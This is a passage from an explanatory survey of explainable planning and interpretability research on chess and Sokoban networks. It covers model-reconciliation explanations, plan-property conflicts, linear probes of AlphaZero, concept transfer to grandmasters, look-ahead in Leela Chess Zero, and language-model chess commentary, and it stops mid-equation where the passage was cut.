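| Unloading takes 1 minute | 8 | 5 |
| The bridge needs a tag, and fetching one takes 5 minutes | 9 | 11 |

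With either of the other two pairs, the bridge is still faster. So the explanation is that the bridge needs a tag and fetching one takes five minutes. The dispatcher still believes that unloading takes two minutes, but this doesn't affect the choice of route.

A simpler method would be to correct only what the user believes about the actions in the plan. Here, that would produce the one useless correction, about unloading, and omit both facts about the tag, because the plan never uses the bridge. Listing every difference between the models avoids that omission but can give the user too much detail. In two of the three domains in the paper's computer experiments, the models had ten differences, and the smallest sufficient explanation included one to three of them. In the third, a logistics domain, the models had five differences, and the explanation needed four or five.

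The smallest explanation can stop working when the user learns something else. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a robot that must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, and whose tucking action also makes it crouch. A user who knows none of this wonders why the robot tucks in its arm. Telling the user that moving requires a tucked arm is enough at first, but if the user later discovers that moving also requires a crouch, the plan seems to lack a step. A longer explanation, that moving requires a crouch and that tucking produces one, still works after any further correction to the user's understanding of the robot.

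The method's main weakness is that it assumes the software knows what the user believes. Chakraborti and colleagues tested no people and instead created the user's model by deleting random parts of the planner's. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) suggests approximating the user's model from past interactions. Replanning doesn't need this knowledge, only a shared vocabulary for actions and objects.

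Finding the smallest explanation can also be slow. With ten differences, it took from under a minute to almost two hours, depending on the problem. Several explanations may also tie for the smallest, and the survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that users value formally equivalent explanations differently.

### Explaining what the user would have to give up

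Sometimes the planner has the same facts as the user, but there isn't enough time or fuel for everything the user wants. A useful answer to "why not this?" then identifies what the user would have to give up. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) describes a tool that computes these conflicts in advance. The user lists plan properties, which can be goals or preferences, such as using the same truck for two packages. The tool finds every minimal conflict, meaning a set of properties that no plan can satisfy together, though dropping any one of them makes the rest achievable.

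Suppose the dispatcher wants the parcel delivered, the bridge crossed and everything finished within 9 minutes. In the planner's model, any two of these goals can be met together, but not all three. Delivering by the ring road takes 8 minutes, crossing the bridge without the parcel also takes 8, and delivering over the bridge takes 10. The three goals form a minimal conflict, so the answer to "why not the bridge?" is that the parcel would arrive too late. Unlike a comparison of two plans, this answer holds for every possible plan.

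Eifler and Hoffmann's pilot had only six participants, all planning researchers. *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger test with online workers, 100 for each of three tasks. Participants chose which properties to enforce, looked at the resulting plan and tried again for up to 30 minutes. Each property was worth points that weren't included in the planner's input, and a higher total earned a larger bonus. Half the participants could ask why a property was missing or why no plan existed.

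| Task | Minimal conflicts | Effect of explanations on points |
|---|---|---|
| A parent's afternoon of errands and lifts | 25 | Significant gain throughout |
| Delivering packages with limited fuel | 37 | Significant gain from 15 minutes on |
| Collecting data with a Mars rover | 102 | No significant gain |

This is better evidence than satisfaction ratings, because participants had to find good compromises. However, Eifler and colleagues removed people from the explanation group if they never asked a question, and applied no equivalent filter to the other group. The explanation group may therefore have contained more engaged people, which could account for part of the gain. Participants rated the explanations about 6 out of 7 for helpfulness in all three tasks, including the rover task, where the benefit was unclear.

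The rover result provides little evidence about real missions. In *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, an earlier version of the study, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues say they simplified the task for laypeople. NASA employees would have been the ideal participants, but the researchers could not use them for administrative reasons.

When people who weren't given explanations said what they would have liked to ask, 16% of their answers concerned conflicts between properties and 14% concerned the rules of the task, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect. A list of conflicts doesn't answer questions about the rules, but model reconciliation could.

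### Asking in ordinary language

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) added language models to this approach. One model translates the user's question into a formal query, conventional software computes the conflicts, and another model puts the result into words. Users can also ask how to make a property possible, and the software returns the smallest sets of other properties to drop.

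In the study, 131 laypeople had 15 minutes with a harder version of the parent's afternoon, which included 19 goals and 224 conflicts. About half used the language models, and the rest chose from fixed questions and got fixed sentences in reply.

| Measure | Language models | Fixed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Reached the maximum score | 10 of 66 | 9 of 65 |
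| Average questions asked | 11.4 | 22.8 |

Participants rated the conversational version as significantly more helpful, although the difference in scores was not statistically significant. They needed fewer questions with it, partly because a single question, such as whether any other goal could be added, could trigger many formal queries. People who asked the language models more questions tended to score higher, but that could be because more motivated participants both asked more and tried harder.

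About 62% of the questions came from suggestions that the software generated. Laypeople in a pilot had struggled to think of questions, so the suggestions may matter as much as the freedom to type anything. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 translations of questions and found 91 correct, but they did not check whether the final answers preserved the meaning of the computed conflicts. The study used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that is now well behind the best, so the error rate would probably be lower today. The scores might not be higher, though, since both groups had access to the same underlying explanations.

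### When the planner missed the better option

Users of a robot motion planner may reasonably suspect that a better path exists than the one it chose. Brandão, Canal and colleagues (2021), in *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, write that these planners could perform worse than people in some situations, because they often stop at the first good path they find in a very large space.

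The software checks whether the robot could follow a path that the user expected. If the path breaks a constraint, the software looks for the nearest one that doesn't. In one test, the planner had a robot reach for a handle, and the imagined user wanted it to approach from the front. On the user's path, the robot would have bumped into an object behind it, so the software found a similar path without the collision and reported that the planner's path still scored better on the planner's objective.

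When the user's path is better by the planner's own measure, the software tells the user what change would have let the planner find it, instead of defending the chosen path. For one planner, it reports that the starting guess would have needed to be closer to the user's path. In another test, a second planner sent the robot around one side of a table after 10 seconds of computing, and the software reported that 30 seconds would have been enough to find the path on the other side.

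Brandão and colleagues showed four such explanations to 29 experienced roboticists. Their median satisfaction with each explanation was 6 out of 7. Three roboticists said the explanation about computing time should also include the reason the other path takes longer to find. The study didn't test whether the explanations helped anyone choose a better path or repair a planner.

### Planners that beat people and planners that save effort

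None of these studies compares a planner's results with those of human experts. Krarup and colleagues' planner missed better plans that turned up when random constraints were added, and Brandão and colleagues expect people to do better at times. The planners in the work on conflicts save people effort, since hardly anyone could work out 224 conflicts by hand in 15 minutes, but people still decide which goals to give up. The methods could also work for superhuman planners, although an expert's alternative would then usually be worse than the planner's choice, and the reason might be much harder to understand than a missing toll tag.

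Solving the Rubik's Cube comes closer to superhuman planning. The puzzle has more than 10¹⁹ configurations, and a solver has to find a path from a scrambled cube to the solved one. *How explainable artificial intelligence can help humans innovate* (Agostinelli, 2021) presents a program from Agostinelli's group as an example of the gap between superhuman AI and human understanding, but gives no figures comparing the program with people. Anyone can watch the program solve a cube on the group's website, but it would be hard to learn the puzzle that way because the program shows the moves without the logic behind them. People instead learn general steps, such as forming a cross and then placing the corners.

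Agostinelli's approach starts from such steps. A person proposes a plan, and the algorithm reports which steps are possible and suggests changes or alternatives. The person then revises the plan and tries again. The user's alternative is therefore a whole method that should work from many scrambled positions, whereas Krarup and colleagues' users question one plan for one problem. A person could remember and reuse a method that survives this process. In 2021 the algorithm could already assess and improve human plans for the cube, but the interface for teaching people was still the group's next step, so the article offers no evidence that anyone had learned from it.

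## Finding concepts and look-ahead inside the network

The search tree doesn't show why a network rates a position highly, so researchers have to study the network's activations. They have looked there for concepts that describe the current position and for traces of future moves.

### Reading a concept with a linear probe

A single position produces thousands of activations at each layer, and none of them comes with a label such as "king safety". A linear probe is a weighted sum that tries to recover a concept from these numbers. The researcher collects many positions with a known score for the concept, records one layer's activations for each position, and fits the weights so that the sum comes as close as possible to the known scores:

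$$g(\mathbf z)=\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf z+b$$

Here $\mathbf z$ is the list of activations, $\mathbf w$ holds one weight for each activation, and $b$ is a constant. Fitting the probe changes only $\mathbf w$ and $b$, not the network. The researcher then measures how well the probe predicts the concept in new positions.

Researchers deliberately limit the probe to a weighted sum because a more powerful probe could compute king safety from the placement of the pieces, and its success would then reveal little about the network. Even a weighted sum sometimes succeeds for reasons unrelated to training, so researchers also fit probes to the raw input and to a copy of the network with random weights. If the probe does much better on the trained network than on either of these, training has made the concept easier to read.

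A probe can detect a concept that the network doesn't use. For example, a layer might have only two activations, where the first is the material balance in pawns and the second is 1 if White has both bishops and 0 otherwise. A probe with weights 0 and 1 would identify the bishop pair perfectly. But if the network computes its value from the first activation alone, changing the second would never change the value. The probe only shows a correlation, so a researcher has to alter the activations to learn whether anything later in the network depends on them.

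*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) assumes that if a network understands a concept, some direction in its activations should separate positions with the concept from positions without it. Finding such a direction does not necessarily mean that the network understands the concept, however. The network in that study plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level but does poorly at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank at the start. A direction that works in ordinary positions may therefore track familiar arrangements of pieces rather than the general idea.

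### When and where human concepts appear in AlphaZero

AlphaZero trained without human games, so there was no obvious reason to expect its network to organise chess the way people do. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it does. Chess suits this test because programmers have already written many human concepts as code. The researchers took the components of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation and added 116 concepts of their own, including specific patterns on the board.

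They fitted a separate probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 blocks of layers, and repeated this for versions of the network saved over a million training steps. They trained each probe on roughly 50,000 to 100,000 positions from human games. The results show when in training, and how deep in the network, each concept becomes readable.

Most of the maps show the same pattern. The probes do badly until about 32,000 training steps. After that, their accuracy rises quickly through the early blocks and levels off by about the tenth. The first half of the network evidently computes most of what the probes can find.

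To see which concepts mattered for the evaluation, McGrath and colleagues also fitted a surrogate model that predicts AlphaZero's value from a handful of human concepts. The main changes during training were as follows:

| Training steps | Change |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material and space begin to help predict the value |
| 8,000 to 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to help, but only a little |
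| 25,000 to 60,000 | The policy settles on the common opening moves |
| 32,000 onwards | King safety, threats and mobility gain substantial weight |
| 128,000 onwards | The relative values of the pieces come close to the textbook ones |

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, studied games between successive versions before he had seen the other results. He thought the version at 16,000 training steps evaluated material only crudely, and that this was the main reason it lost all 100 games to the version at 32,000. The main improvement he saw at 64,000 steps was in king safety. His account agrees well with the table, and it is useful evidence because he based it on the games rather than the network's activations.

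A probe can recover a concept that the network makes little use of. One example is imbalance, a Stockfish term that adjusts the score for particular combinations of pieces. A probe can recover it from AlphaZero's early blocks but not from the last one, and it adds almost nothing to the prediction of AlphaZero's value output. A researcher who had probed only the early blocks could easily have concluded that AlphaZero evaluates positions partly by imbalance.

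A network can also become harder to interpret as its play improves. Late in training, Stockfish's scores for threats and material became harder to recover from AlphaZero's network. AlphaZero had probably developed its own versions of these concepts rather than dropped them, as Stockfish's network seems to have done with king safety.

Some of AlphaZero's choices may have no conceptual reason. In the Ruy Lopez opening, many experts consider Black's knight move to f6 and pawn move to a6 equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained the system four times. Two of the networks gave the knight move about 90% probability, while the other two gave it less than 8% and strongly preferred the pawn move. Each network's preference between the two moves was an accident of training.

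McGrath and colleagues also looked at positions where a probe for Stockfish's total score was far too favourable to White. In all 12 of the most extreme cases, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. Stockfish's formula leaves out such captures because its search handles them, but AlphaZero's activations seemed to reflect the capture already. This was an early hint that the network itself does some looking ahead.

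### Searching for concepts that people lack

A probe can find only concepts that someone has specified in advance. McGrath and colleagues also split the activations into recurring components without using human labels, but could not explain most of the components in the later layers. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) set out to find concepts in the network that people don't have and then teach them to people.

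Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's search to label their data, so no human had to. When the search rates one continuation above another, it in effect labels the two as better and worse. From AlphaZero's games, the researchers selected positions in which two strong versions of its network, 75 rating points apart, ranked different moves as best. These positions should involve something that AlphaZero learned late. For each position, they paired the continuation the search chose with one it rejected, and skipped pairs that the search had rated about equally.

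They then recorded the network's activations at each position along both continuations, and looked for a list of weights, the concept vector $\mathbf v$, that gives the chosen continuation the higher score at every step:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert\mathbf v\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbf v\cdot\mathbf z_t^{+}\ \ge\ \mathbf v\cdot\mathbf z_t^{-}\quad\text{for every } t\le T$$

Here $\mathbf z_t^{+}$ and $\mathbf z_t^{-}$ are the activations after $t$ plies of the chosen and rejected continuations, and $T$ is the length of the continuation. Minimising $\lVert\mathbf v\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute weights, makes the vector sparse by setting most of its weights to zero. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally the best. A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality as printed, so a working version must also require a margin between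 the two scores.

In this invented example, the layer has three activations, each continuation is two plies long, and the margin must be at least 1. The table shows each activation in the chosen continuation minus the same activation in the rejected one.

| Activation | After ply 1 | After ply 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 3 | −1 |
| Third | 0 | 1 |

The second activation differs most after one ply, but its difference has the wrong sign after two. The best solution puts a weight of 0.5 on the first activation and zero on the others, which gives a margin of 1 both times. Without the first activation, the solution would put weights of 1/3 and 4/3 on the other two, for a total of 1.67.

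In a real layer, far more vectors could separate two continuations, since the largest layer that Schut and colleagues used has 16,384 activations. They narrowed the choice by adding rejected continuations that branch off at later plies. They also reversed the inequality in some cases, because a plan can be good for what it prevents. For example, a continuation that avoids losing a piece should score lower on "losing a piece" than the one the search rejected.

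### Keeping what is teachable and new

Most of the vectors were useless. Some described familiar ideas, and others fitted only one position. Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove such vectors.

The first filter tests whether a concept can be taught to another program. For each concept vector, the researchers collected prototypes, which are positions where that vector separates the chosen continuation from a rejected one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero's network that chose the same move as the final network in fewer than 20% of these positions. The researchers trained it on some of the prototypes, labelled with AlphaZero's moves, and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, labelled the same way.

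Students trained on prototypes improved much more than those trained on random positions. They even did better on the random test positions, which suggests that the prototypes were good training material in general as well as examples of one idea. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student played them as well as AlphaZero did after another 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training.

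The second filter measures novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network, and extracted the main directions of variation from each set of activations. They kept a concept vector only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than those from the grandmasters' games, however many directions they used from each set.

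The teachability stage removed 97.6% of the candidates and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest, so about 17 in every 1,000 survived.

The novelty score is an imperfect measure of what people know. It compares the vector with AlphaZero's internal representations of positions that grandmasters have reached, but a grandmaster may understand an idea that seldom occurs in tournament games. The vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, which may give AlphaZero's directions an advantage. Passing the filter is good evidence that an idea is unusual in human play, but weaker evidence that no human has had it.

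### What four world champions learned

Schut and colleagues then tested the surviving concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each test, and no two players had the same set. The study had three phases:

1. The player solved 12 or 16 puzzles without help.
2. The player saw the same puzzles again, now with the continuations that AlphaZero had calculated.
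3. The player solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

Puzzles were assigned at random to the first or last test. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Reported gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 |

The 15 in the last row is probably a misprint for 16, since 7 of 15 would be a gain of 9 points. With that correction, the four players together went from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 52, or from 25% to 46%.

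Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. If each concept is one observation, the published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would probably still pass a conventional significance test, but only narrowly.

The bigger problem is that the study had no control group of human players who solved the second set of puzzles after studying something else, such as AlphaZero's continuations from unrelated positions. It did make this comparison for the program students. After a dozen puzzles in which the natural move was wrong, a strong player may simply start to look for unnatural moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but reply that world-class players look for non-obvious ideas anyway and should be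 harder to prime. That is reasonable, but the player who improved the most had started with 0 of 12, and so had the most room to benefit from a change of attitude.

One concept illustrates what the players were trying to learn. In the first puzzle, the grandmaster chose to develop a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero instead plays the bishop to g5 and retreats to e3 only after a black pawn attacks it from h6. The purpose of the detour becomes clear several moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White stands better after this sacrifice because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, and the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were not there. In the second puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the training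 and two of four afterwards.

It is hard to say what the two positions have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that both plans use tactical threats to reach long-term goals, but warn that this description may miss part of the idea. They also linked the concept vector to human concepts in a graph and found it related to gaining space and to recapturing. The players saw only positions and moves, with no label or description of the concept.

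Teaching by example has an advantage here because no one had to invent a plausible verbal explanation that might have misrepresented the network. Chess teachers use themed puzzles in much the same way. But nobody can check whether the players learned the idea in the vector or some other feature that the puzzles happened to share. A player who has learned from examples also can't explain the idea to a colleague, which was part of what Anand missed.

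Still, this is the closest that work on a superhuman game network has come to Michie's ultra-strong criterion, because experts at the limit of human skill did better on new problems after seeing what the machine had found. The experiment did not compare this improvement with the effect of unaided study. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, which seems right.

### Future moves in Leela's activations

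The concepts in the grandmaster study came from the network and its search together. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the policy network of Leela Chess Zero can look ahead with the search switched off. The network then chooses a move in a single pass through its 15 layers, and it still reaches a rating above 2600 on Lichess.

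Leela's network is a transformer, the design that language models use, with a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Components called attention heads carry information between squares. This makes the network unusually easy to study, because a researcher can examine one square's activations and trace where that information goes.

Most positions don't require looking ahead, so Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that seemed to. Of 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solves but a weaker version of it does not. In one, White puts a knight on g6, a black pawn has to take it, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. If Leela finds the knight move by looking ahead, its activations should contain information about h4 before any piece has moved.

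The main test is activation patching:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the right move.
2. Make a small change to the position, such as adding a pawn, that affects Leela's choice a lot and the weaker network's choice very little. Run the network on this version too.
3. Run the original puzzle again, but at one layer replace the activations of one square with those from the changed version.
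4. See how far the probability of the right move falls.

A large fall in the right move's probability means that the patched square held information the network needed. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third ply would land (h4 in the example) had an average effect equivalent to cutting that probability from 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues also looked at the other squares in each puzzle, except the square of the first move and the square they had changed. Patching the most important of these was equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

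The important square also changes with depth. In the early layers it is the one that differs between the two positions, in the middle layers it is h4, and in the last layers it is g6, where the knight is about to go. The network seems to carry the result back from the later move to the earlier one. Jenner and colleagues found an attention head in the twelfth layer that often does this. They set the strength of that head's connection between the two squares to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the damage was at least equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18%. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together did much less damage.

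Other heads connect squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. When the third ply was a rook move, blocking the information that rook heads carried from the rook's landing square did serious damage in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces did little. This is consistent with the network working out what a rook on h4 would attack.

Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to find the square a piece moves to on the third ply by comparing the activations of pairs of squares. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same probe on a network with random weights.

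Together these results are much stronger evidence than a probe alone, because the interventions show that the network depends on the information the probe can read. The results apply to difficult puzzles that Leela solves, and the effects were weaker when the opponent's reply didn't land on the same square as the first move. Jenner and colleagues couldn't explain why the squares of the opponent's reply mattered less, and they didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play.

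Two follow-up papers address that last point. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) finds that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, although how far ahead it looks depends heavily on the position. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of the network with simplified versions in which few components are active at a time, so that a person can trace the path from position to move. They also found signs that the network considers several moves in parallel. Their detailed account is a case study and is far from a general description of how Leela plays.

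### Changing a plan to see whether it matters

Patching and blocking show that the network performs worse without certain information. A more demanding test is to write different information into the network and predict what it will do. Researchers have done this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable.

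Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban on an 8 × 8 grid with four boxes. The network has no search program or built-in model of how the boxes move, but it goes through its layers three times before each action and keeps a memory between actions. The researchers say that such a network plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

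The researchers began with probes for two facts about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either answer can be "never". Because these facts concern the future, the researchers could label the squares only after the network had finished each level. Each probe had only 160 weights and received only the activations for the square in question. These probes did far better than probes given the board itself.

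When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though some paths had gaps, such as a missing arrow in the middle. Several paths grew at a time, both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one level, the arrows first formed a short route that could not work, which was then replaced by a longer one. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes from these drawings and is only suggestive, because people chose and interpreted the examples.

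The arrows could still be a by-product. A network that acts by simple rules might also contain information about where those rules will take it. Suppose a box can reach its target through a left or a right corridor, and the arrows go left. A researcher can take the direction in the activations that the probe associates with "push right" and add it at the fork. There are two informative outcomes:

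- The network pushes the box right and carries on down that corridor. The altered activations then control what it does.
- The probe now shows an arrow to the right, but the box still goes left. The probe was reading something that the network doesn't act on.

Adding a random direction of the same size is a useful control because it shows whether any disturbance would have the same effect. A random change can make a network play badly, but it is very unlikely to make it carry out the plan the researcher intended. Bush and colleagues report that, by adding specific directions, they could steer the network into forming and carrying out plans of their choice.

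Bush and colleagues also found that the plans appeared at the same point in training as the ability to play better when given extra time to compute, which is another sign of planning. They credit Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) with showing that benefit in networks of this type. A later Sokoban study by Taufeeque and colleagues also identified planning mechanisms that affect the network's output.

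Sokoban is a much simpler case than chess. A Sokoban plan has to consist of steps and pushes on particular squares, so the researchers could guess in advance what one would look like. No one has a comparable list of components for the plans behind AlphaZero's quiet queen moves.

### Solutions that the network finds and then discards

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) show in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that a network's look-ahead can affect its output without explaining the move it plays. They studied the same Leela network as Jenner and colleagues, and used a technique called the logit lens to find which move the network would have played if it had stopped after each layer.

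Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer already had the right move but the final output gave another move a higher probability. They call these forgotten puzzles, and nearly half end in checkmate. They repeated the earlier tests on this set and found that the look-ahead still worked. Patching the landing square of the third ply still reduced the right move's probability, and a probe could still read that ply with up to 79% accuracy.

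In 87% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues measured how strongly the policy at each layer favours moves that improve particular Stockfish concepts. The early and middle layers favour attacking moves, while the late layers give more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. They explain this as a learned general preference for safe play, which is usually sensible but sometimes overrides a correct calculation.

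To test this, they shifted the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 new solutions and 129 new failures.

With the same shift, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. The published percentages imply that these made up a little under half of the 519. Since those puzzles had no hidden solution to restore, the shift seems partly to make the network choose riskier moves in general, which helps in puzzles because so many of them depend on a sacrifice. A preference for safety probably causes many of the failures, but the experiment is less direct evidence of this than the recovery rate suggests.

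Removing the late layers would not help either. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different depths, the final layer alone added about 600 rating points. With enough search, the full engine also finds the right move in the forgotten puzzles, although it needs more playouts than it would with the policy from the layer before the final one. In 97% of these puzzles, the value output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the network's choice.

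Even if a network's activations represent a rook mate on h4, that may not explain its move, because the network may still have played something else. An explanation of a particular move has to trace the calculation from those activations all the way to the output.

### What an outside user lacks

All of this work requires the network's weights, which rules out the methods for most commercial systems, and for AlphaZero itself outside its developer. McGrath and colleagues did not release the network's weights, and Schut and colleagues could not share its code or games. Leela is open to everyone, which is a large part of the reason that the work on look-ahead concentrates on it. (QUEEN, a system that connects Leela's activations to a language model, relies on the same openness.)

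The methods also need many examples. McGrath and colleagues used up to 100,000 labelled positions for each concept. They could label them automatically only because Stockfish's programmers had already written code for the concepts. Jenner and colleagues discarded more than 97% of their puzzles and needed a weaker version of the same network to select the ones they kept. In a field with fewer recorded cases and no such code, experts would have to label the examples by hand.

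Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Each of Jenner and colleagues' experiments took at most a few hours on one fast graphics chip, and their code is public. Repeating the grandmaster study would take even less computing power, because Schut and colleagues published all the puzzles they used. Anyone who can recruit enough strong players could do so with a control group, without access to AlphaZero.

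## Turning engine decisions into words

A chess coach explains a move in sentences, and most players would like an engine to do the same, but engines output only moves and numbers. Language models write fluently about chess, but they are often wrong about why a move is good, or even where the pieces are.

In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models make wrong claims when they explain chess moves. They asked six models to explain moves from 325 positions, split the commentary into small claims, and had one of the six, GPT-5.4, check each claim with chess software. When the models wrote without chess software, 22.0% of GPT-5.4's claims were wrong, as were more than half of the claims from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model.

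When GPT-5.4 could use chess tools, including Stockfish, its error rate fell to 9.2%, but its commentary covered only 44% of the ideas that strong human annotators had considered important, the same share as without the tools. Tools raised coverage for some other models, but the best result was 61%. A comment gets no credit for a sound idea that the annotators left out, so these coverage figures are probably too low. Even so, tools seem to improve the accuracy of commentary much more than its selection of important ideas.

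### Commentary before large language models

The first systems learned from comments written by people. *Learning to Generate Move-by-Move Commentary for Chess Games* (Jhamtani, Gangal and colleagues, 2018) collected more than 298,000 pairs of moves and comments from an online forum and trained a neural network to write similar comments. People rated its plain descriptions of moves about as correct and fluent as the forum's. *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine* (Zang et al., 2019) then trained a neural chess engine together with the text generator.

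In *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines*, Lee, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the chess engine Leela to evaluate moves and a language model to write the comments. They extracted tags, such as "mistake" or a suggested move, from each human comment and trained the language model to write comments that matched the tags. For a new position, the tags come from Leela. If White's winning chance would be 60% after the best move but is 45% after the move played, the 15-point gap determines the quality tag. The verdict can therefore be far better than one from the amateurs who wrote the training comments.

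Crowdworkers preferred these comments to those from Jhamtani and colleagues' system in at least 72% of cases. But Lee and colleagues also tested a model that had no access to the position or the move, and for move descriptions, crowdworkers preferred the full system to this model only 55% of the time. People evidently like a fluent generic comment almost as much as one about the actual game, so preference alone is weak evidence that a comment is true.

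### Telling the language model which concepts changed

A tag such as "mistake" judges a move without explaining why. In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024) tried to supply the reason with linear probes on Leela's network. For each concept, such as king safety or passed pawns (pawns with no enemy pawn in their way), they used Stockfish 8 to score 200,000 positions, then fitted a probe to separate the top 5% from the bottom 5%.

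To explain a move, the method scores every concept before and after the move and ranks the concepts by how much their scores changed. GPT-4o then writes the comment using the top-ranked concepts, the engine's evaluation and a list of the attacks on the board. In one example, Black moves its queen to d3. GPT-4o predicted an illegal reply, a White pawn moving from g2 to g6, when it had only the engine's evaluation. When it also had the concepts, it wrote that the queen supports Black's passed pawn on c3.

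Five strong club players judged comments on 50 moves and marked the kinds of error they found:

| Error | GPT-4o alone | With engine | With engine and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal moves or missing pieces | 46% | 28% | 20% |
| Misjudged tactics | 46% | 40% | 26% |
| Misjudged long-term advantage | 28% | 26% | 28% |
| Wrong verdict on the move | 32% | 30% | 34% |

The concepts reduced the simpler errors but not the misjudgements of long-term advantage, which a player would most want an engine to correct. This may be partly because the method compares only the positions just before and just after the move, when a long-term advantage often hasn't appeared yet. A change in a concept's score also doesn't show that Leela chose the move because of that concept, for the same reason that a successful probe doesn't show that a network uses a concept.

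Kim and colleagues also built an automatic judge from a language model with access to engine analysis. Its ratings matched human ratings better than older measures of word overlap did. But Hebbar and colleagues describe a comment that this judge rated 4.9 out of 5 even though two of its three main claims contained errors.

### Passing on activations instead of text

All these systems reduce the engine's output to a few words or numbers before the language model receives it. In *Exploring Collaboration between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, S I, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested how much is lost this way by training two versions of the same 14-billion-parameter language model. Both received Leela's top moves as text, with a probability and a value for each. One also received Leela's activations, which a small network had converted into 32 vectors that the language model could read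 like words.

The version with activations scored 0.75 for game commentary, compared with 0.40 for the text-only version. Twelve players rated at least 1700 preferred its commentary in 72% of 180 comparisons, and its lead was larger for insight than for accuracy. The improvement depended on using activations from a strong chess network. When the researchers filled the 32 places with vectors from a plain board encoder instead, the commentary score was 0.29.

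S I and colleagues call the gap "verbalization debt" and conclude that text is a structural bottleneck. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the text contained only a short list of moves and numbers. Adding main lines, refutations or concept scores might have closed part of the gap.

### How QUEEN works

QUEEN also gives a language model access to Leela's activations, but its training aims directly at explanation. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, describe a system with three parts:

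- Leela's network reads the position. Its weights stay fixed.
- SmolLM3, a small general-purpose language model, writes the explanation.
- A bridge of 16 cross-attention blocks carries information from Leela's layers to every second layer of the language model, up to its 31st.

Cross-attention lets the language model draw on different squares as it writes each word. In simplified form, each block changes the language model's activations $\mathbf d$ as follows:

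$$\mathbf d\leftarrow\mathbf d+\tanh(\alpha)\sum_{s=1}^{64}a_s\,W\mathbf e_s$$

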